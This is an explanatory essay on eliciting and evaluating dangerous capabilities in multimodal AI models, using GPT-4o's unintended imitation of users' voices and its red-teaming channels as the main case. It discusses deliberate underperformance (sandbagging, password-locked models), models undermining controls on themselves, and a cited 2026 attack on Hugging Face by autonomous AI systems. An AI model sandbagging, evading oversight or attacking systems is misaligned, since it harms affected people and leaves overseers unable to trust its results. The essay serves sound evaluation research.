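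One reply is that revealing an ability takes much less information than teaching it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which measures how unlikely it considered the correct answer. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. They then compare these losses with the finished model's average loss on new examples:

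EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here EDL is the *excess description length*, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, and L is the final average loss. If the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and L is 0.5, then EDL is 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 3 bits, most of which comes from the first example.

When training reveals an ability, EDL per example typically falls steadily as the training set grows. The model can already do several things, and the examples show which one the user wants. Given "What is 2 + 2?", it could answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration may be enough to show which is wanted.

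When training teaches something new, EDL per example may rise for a while, because the model has to see several parts of the skill before it can predict well. If the examples also teach an answer format, EDL per example can fall at first even if the skill is new, because models learn formats quickly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The related study *Bits That Count* found that a few bits, often from a single example, could elicit a large part of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability. Teaching a model to reach similar performance took orders of magnitude more information. In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe, teaching a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information needed later by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference.

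#### Changing very little of the model

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many of a model's parameters are trained. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from training all of them. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters seem too few to hold a complex new skill, but they could plausibly help the model use one it already had.

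In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 examples of written reasoning substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. If the examples had contained everything needed to learn the skill, the smaller models should arguably have improved too. But larger models may learn faster from the same examples, which weakens this evidence.

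An evaluator can run three simpler checks:

- Test on tasks that the examples don't solve. A model that memorised moves or phrases should then do badly.
- Give the same examples to a similar model that probably lacks the skill. If it improves just as much, the examples may be teaching.
- Shuffle the answers among the examples and train again. If the score still rises, the model is probably picking up the format or some other cue.

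For some decisions, the distinction hardly matters. If ten examples are enough to make a model dangerous and users can fine-tune it, the developer should count the result either way. The distinction matters more for a closed model that users can only prompt. A large gain from fine-tuning shows that such a model may be close to showing an ability, but not that users can elicit it with prompts.

### Which failures to fix

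METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone else could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model gives up early | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the development set, but leave remaining failures in the final score |
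| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it during the test, or fix it in development and accept the failures that remain |

A refusal is also spurious in this sense, because it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR's categories work well for channel combinations. If the invented model translates a recording correctly but puts the result in the wrong field, the failure is spurious, whereas confusing two speakers' words is probably a real failure.

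Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate ability if the task had a second obstacle later. Rerunning the task is better if the budget allows.

METR suggests continuing elicitation until the evaluator has fixed all major kinds of failure, or at least the five most important if fixing those only exposes new ones. The evaluator should then read every failed test attempt and record why it failed. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a password-locked one. If the procedure can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

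METR calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet tested the categories experimentally. The recommendations date from 2024, so the advice on basic tools is now less useful than the method for handling failures.

### When the result limits the risk

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a provider's test result as a lower bound on a model's capability, since someone else may elicit more. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the extra assumptions needed to infer an upper bound from a test result.

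How to elicit a capability depends on what might bring it out later, such as a person who finds a better prompt or retrains the model. Testers can stand in for that person if they have at least as much skill, time and access. AISI similarly uses elicitation to compare what different malicious actors could achieve with their expertise and computing resources. A team that knows only the chat window therefore can't stand in for a customer who controls the system message and tools.

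The other possibility is that ordinary use supplies an input that unlocks behaviour absent from the test. This is harder to rule out because nobody has to be looking for the behaviour. A user might upload a video and ask the model to continue it without knowing that the combination is unusual.

Redwood Research examines two ways to argue that a test has covered this possibility. A developer can prompt a version trained to help with any request, but must then list the reasons why that version might still underperform and show that none is likely to matter. Or the developer can fine-tune for the particular ability, which requires three things:

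1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must also do so on the training tasks. Oak broke this condition when the team trained it on other tasks.
2. The training must reward better performance. Human demonstrations may fail here if the model could do better with a strategy that no human would use.
3. The training must actually remove the underperformance. A few demonstrations may not be enough, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a good strategy that the model never tries.

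The first condition conflicts with the usual advice to test on tasks unlike the examples. That advice reduces the risk of teaching the model the answer by accident, but it may leave a narrow form of underperformance in place. An evaluator can report results on both similar and different tasks, though the two results measure different things.

Even a sound bound applies only to fixed conditions. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as prompting and training methods improve, and restrict access if the results get worse. Redwood Research points out that when the weights are public, no team of testers can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore argues for thorough elicitation before weights are released, and for funding independent testers to try what the provider can't.

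## How to judge an evaluation that tested only the intended interfaces

Most people who rely on a dangerous-capability evaluation never run the tests themselves. They have to work out from the developer's report which channels the testers used and how broadly the conclusions apply. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a good first example because the company came across an unwanted ability during testing and described its tests in some detail.

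### GPT-4o and the user's voice

GPT-4o accepts any mixture of text, sound, pictures and video, and processes all of it with a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, reports that on rare occasions during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

OpenAI trained the model to speak in the voice of a sample in its standing instructions, which users don't see. The user's speech reaches the same network through another channel. The model may sometimes have taken its voice from that speech instead of the sample, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

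Voice imitation only partly fits the definition of an unadvertised capability. OpenAI documented it, but as a risk rather than a function. It is also unclear whether the ability was untrained. In the later stage of training, the correct answer was always in the sample's voice, so those examples never rewarded copying the user. But the model had already trained on audio, and people in ordinary recordings keep speaking in their own voices. The model may have learned from this to continue in whatever voice came last.

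OpenAI names fraud and false information as the main dangers. Anyone who could supply the voice sample might get the model to speak as a relative or an employer. The company therefore allows only preset voices. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the speech as the model produces it and cuts it off if the voice is wrong.

In OpenAI's internal test, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 in English, meaning it caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision was 0.96, so 4% of its alarms interrupted speech in the right voice. In other languages, recall was the same and precision was 0.95.

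These are good results, but OpenAI doesn't state how many recordings it used. A classifier that caught all 59 wrong voices in a test, for example, could still miss 5% of them in use. The classifier also doesn't remove the ability, so it protects people only while OpenAI runs it between the model and the user.

### The channels OpenAI tested

More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o between March and June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them and tested the model in four phases:

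| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | One turn |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, image, text | Audio, text | One or several turns |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, image, text | Audio, image, text | Several turns |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Several turns, in real time |

Only the last phase of OpenAI's red teaming used the phone app. The other phases used an internal tool, so the testing went beyond the intended interface. OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do as well as check for known risks.

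Even so, the four phases didn't make every pairing of inputs and outputs available. Four kinds of input can appear in 15 combinations and three kinds of output in seven, which gives 105 pairings. At most 51 of these were available, and all the missing ones involve video. The gap may be less serious if the model handles video much like a series of pictures. Testers also may not have tried every pairing that was available.

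The formal tests of dangerous capabilities were narrower. They followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks, and covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomous action. A footnote in the card describes most of these tests as using text and vision, but the section on the tests describes them as tests of text, with audio added for persuasion, so a reader can't tell how much of this testing involved pictures.

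OpenAI tried hard to elicit some of the model's capabilities through text. It gave the model hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use and ten attempts at each of 172 security challenges. The model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. For the biology tests, OpenAI trained a version that answered without refusing. These results are informative about typed requests, but they don't measure what speech or pictures would add.

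To test speech, OpenAI converted existing text tests into audio with its own speech generator, Voice Engine, and usually scored only the words of the reply. This let it reuse many established tests, but it limited what they could reveal:

- Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left such tasks out or rewrote them.
- Generated speech lacks much of the background noise, interruption and emotion of real conversations.
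- A transcript doesn't record the voice, so an answer in the user's own voice would get full marks if the words were right.

The voice classifier needed its own test because of that last limitation. An evaluator who adds a new input channel can still miss the capabilities it elicits if the scoring covers only the old kind of output.

On the converted safety tests, the model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI considers this strong evidence that the model's training to refuse carried over to speech. Unsafe answers still rose from 5% in text to 7% in audio, although the size of the increase is uncertain because the figures are rounded and OpenAI doesn't state the number of tests. OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less reliable, a problem that a test with clean, generated speech would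 miss.

Persuasion was the only category that OpenAI tested in both text and voice. OpenAI rated text a medium risk, by a small margin, and voice a low risk. In text, the model was no more persuasive overall than professional writers, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. In the voice study, which had over 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65%.

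These studies don't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive in speech than in writing, because the text study measured opinions on political topics and the voice study measured hypothetical party preferences. To isolate the effect of the channel, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read or hear the same arguments.

### Evaluations since GPT-4o

More recent accounts often describe which risk the testers examined but not which inputs they used. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of GPT-5 covering long unsupervised tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. The list doesn't show whether the testers typed their requests, spoke them or supplied pictures. A test of laboratory planning, for example, might use photographs of an experiment or only a written plan.

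OpenAI's misuse tests of gpt-oss sensibly matched what people could do with the published weights. But those models take only text, so the tests offer little guidance on models that take or produce speech, pictures or video.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' elicitation methods, using the European code's examples of what to vary. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on weapons. The code's examples don't include input format, so a company could do well on all of them after testing only typed text.

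The detailed evidence on Veo 3 and Sora 2 comes mainly from studies of drawing, mazes and school mathematics, which were not designed to measure danger. For each risk, a useful system card for a video model would name the inputs testers supplied and the part of the output they scored. It would also state whether they switched off the prompt rewriter and the safety filters.

### Few documented cases involve severe harm

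The documented cases of untrained combinations are mostly harmless. Whisper translated speech into German, language models played chess, Veo 3 solved small mazes and π0.7 folded shirts on a new robot. None of these cases involves a weapon, a serious cyberattack or a loss of human control. GPT-4o's voice imitation comes closest to a dangerous ability, but it happened rarely and unintentionally in OpenAI's tests, and training may have covered it.

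The published record is a poor guide to how common dangerous cases are. Researchers tend to choose harmless tasks for work they intend to publish, and a company that found a dangerous combination would have good reason to keep the details secret. But secrecy isn't evidence that such cases exist. An evaluator who asks for extra testing should present the danger as a possibility that follows from how these models work, without suggesting that many severe cases have already been found.

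### Testing the product

Suppose a company offers a voice assistant that takes only speech, uses preset voices and filters every answer. Its safety team could reasonably argue that the assistant itself is the right thing to test. A capability causes no harm unless someone can use it, and testing unreachable combinations takes time away from testing the ones customers use every day.

The software around a model also affects the risk, so testing the model alone can be misleading. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

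It is hard to work out which capabilities people can reach. GPT-4o imitated the voices of users who weren't trying to clone one, so its documented features were a poor guide even to ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards in the released version can also obscure the limits of what the model can do.

Employees can access much more of a model than customers can, often months earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it.

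A product test can support a decision about the current product, provided the testers tried everything its users can reach. The result no longer applies once the company adds a channel or changes a filter. The test also can't show that the model lacks an ability, which is what people need to know if the weights might become public.

### Relying on text tests

Text tests are cheap to run and easy to grade, and they suit some of the most serious risks. Planning a cyberattack or developing a weapon takes knowledge and reasoning, and a model is unlikely to know more chemistry when a question is spoken than when it is typed. If knowledge is the main limit, a model should not score much higher through any other channel than it does in text. Results from GPT-4o give some support for this, since its refusals were almost the same in speech as in text and its persuasion rating was higher in text.

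A higher average in text isn't enough to establish a ceiling, though. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, typed and then spoken:

| | Solves when spoken | Fails when spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Solves when typed | 33 | 7 |
| Fails when typed | 3 | 57 |

The model completes 40 of 100 tasks in text and 36 in speech, including three that it failed in text. Someone who could use both channels would therefore get 43 tasks done. The evaluator should repeat those three tasks, because luck could also produce a few such results. If the model keeps completing them in speech, even the higher text score understates what it can do.

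A model is more likely to exceed its text score with pictures than with speech, because pictures can carry information that the user can't put into words. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth from an image, though it often made mistakes with complicated figures. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to describe, but can take a photograph. A written troubleshooting question removes this difficulty, because whoever wrote it has already picked out the relevant details.

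Some harms are limited by skill rather than knowledge, and a written answer can't show whether a model can copy a voice, produce a convincing fake video or control a robot. After testing GPT-4o's medical knowledge in text, OpenAI noted that further work would have to establish whether those results carry over to audio, as the model's refusals did.

Text tests give a reasonable first estimate of risk when the danger comes from written information or plans. An evaluator can check the estimate by running a sample of the same tasks through the other channels, starting with images. For harms that depend on sound, images or movement, the text score is close to irrelevant.

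### Testing every channel

A channel that is closed today may open later if the developer adds features or publishes the weights, or if someone steals them. An attacker needs only one working combination and can take as long as necessary to find it. If the developer publishes the weights, tests it postponed until after release will come too late to prevent misuse.

A model can quickly gain new interfaces, as GPT-4o did. Outside testers were still red teaming its programming interface when OpenAI published its system card. Charnock and colleagues cite it as a model that customers can fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. Both the programming interface and fine-tuning give people settings that the phone app doesn't offer.

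But if "every channel" means every combination, the demand can't realistically be met. The invented model with five input formats had only 360 combinations. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes 299 failed attempts per combination, or 107,640 per task. A set of 172 hacking challenges like OpenAI's would require about 18.5 million attempts. Most of these would test combinations that nobody has reason to think are dangerous.

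A more practical rule is to use every channel in at least one test of each severe risk, then cover pairs of settings and the highest-priority combinations. For a closed model, it can be reasonable to postpone testing a channel that only a few employees can use, as long as the company tests it before opening it to customers and keeps the weights secure until then. The argument for full coverage gets stronger as either condition becomes harder to guarantee.

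### What the European code requires

The European code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models was due to start on 2 August 2026.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets the aim of elicitation as measuring the full range of what a model can likely do. Its definition of "model" includes widely used versions as well as the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A company that follows the code therefore can't assess only the finished product.

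The code also lists tool use and the ability to process images, audio and video among possible sources of risk. It suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and rerunning tests while changing individual parts, such as the prompts or safeguards. These provisions give an evaluator good reason to test several channels, although they don't require testing every one.

The code also requires independent outside evaluations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models "similarly safe" to a model that has already met the code's requirements.

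A model with a hidden ability could qualify for the second exemption. The exemption covers a model that scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant light benchmarks, brings no foreseeable new danger, and has no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk materially. If a company adds speech to a text model and reruns only the text benchmarks, the scores might not change. The company would still have to consider the new channel as a known difference, but it wouldn't know about an ability that nobody had looked for. A regulator should therefore ask which channels the benchmarks used before accepting the comparison.

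### What access evaluators need

The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, based on access to the model, information about it and time. The last column applies their levels to channel combinations:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Use for channel combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
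| AL1 | Prompting, including versions without refusals; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions, tools, main safeguards and broad facts about training data | At least 20 business days | Try any combination that the test interface accepts |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control of sampling and token probabilities | Also detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Restrict the output, as Peng and colleagues did with Whisper, or train on a few examples |
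| AL3 | Also internal signals, custom training objectives and full access to filters | Also detailed breakdowns of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Adjust internal signals, as Park and colleagues did, and check claims that a combination was untrained |

They interpret AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as the current state of the art, which they consider clearly within reach for leading companies. AL3 is more experimental and poses greater security risks, since someone with access to a model's internals could learn how to copy parts of it. They acknowledge that the code is open to other interpretations.

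Time, documentation and direct access to the network each help testers with a different problem. Testers who have a week and can only send prompts can find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design a new test or repair a failed one. Extra documentation is of little use without time to read it, and it can't replace direct access when the fault is inside the network.

The levels don't specify which channels the evaluator can use. Charnock and colleagues mention input formats only in connection with training data. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a model's text functions but no way to send it a recording. Outside testers of GPT-4o had a similar limitation. OpenAI worked with METR and Apollo Research after releasing the model with text output only, and the two organizations' assessments concentrated on text and vision. An access agreement should list the available inputs and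 outputs separately from the depth of access.

### Access in late 2026

In autumn 2026, leading developers began to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes, the METR team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them.

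METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence behind METR's wider conclusions, so readers couldn't check it. Under this arrangement, METR had the right to report the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

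OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use, and to the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

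Both periods are longer than the 20 business days in the code, and much longer than the week that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outsiders would get the same kind of access as an employee, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), objecting to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's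 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

For unadvertised capabilities, the more relevant limit is what the assessments cover. The scopes that Mowshowitz quotes cover misaligned behaviour, monitoring and the internal workings of models, but not untried combinations of inputs. METR might test some combinations, since it can set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments within one large training run. But even an evaluator with a desk at the company and months of access may not check whether the speech or image channel changes what a model can do.

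### Questions to put to an evaluation report

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Readers can do the same with a published report. These questions test whether the evidence covers the claim, with the GPT-4o card as the example:

| Question | Answer for GPT-4o |
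|---|---|
| What exactly does the developer claim? | Low risk in cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy; medium in persuasion; minimal remaining risk of unauthorised voices |
| Which channels exist, and who can reach them? | The card lists the inputs and outputs clearly. Users can't change the voice sample, and red teaming of the programming interface was unfinished |
| Which channels did each test use? | Mostly text. The card is inconsistent about vision, and only persuasion has a separate audio result |
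| Which part of the output did testers score? | Usually the words alone, with a separate check on the voice |
| How hard did they try to elicit the ability? | Tools and ten attempts for hacking, and a version without refusals for biology. Apollo's agent tests used only modest elicitation |
| Does the claim depend on a safeguard? | Yes for voices, which rely on presets and a classifier |
| What could outsiders test? | METR and Apollo concentrated on text and vision, after a release with text output only |

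The evidence that testers elicited a model's full capabilities isn't equally strong for every risk. *GPT-4o system card*, an outside commentary, found it unclear whether much better prompts or supporting software were possible in the persuasion and autonomy tests. Low scores in those categories therefore deserve less confidence than the number of trials alone would justify.

The card gives good reason to believe that OpenAI's safeguards would stop most voice imitation in ChatGPT, and that GPT-4o was weak at hacking when given typed requests. It gives little basis for judging whether speech, pictures or video would make the model more dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. With modest effort, OpenAI could have tested part of this by rerunning a sample of the biology questions with photographs and a sample of the hacking challenges with screenshots. It could also have measured how often the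 model copied a voice with the classifier switched off, which would have shown how much of the protection came from the model's training.
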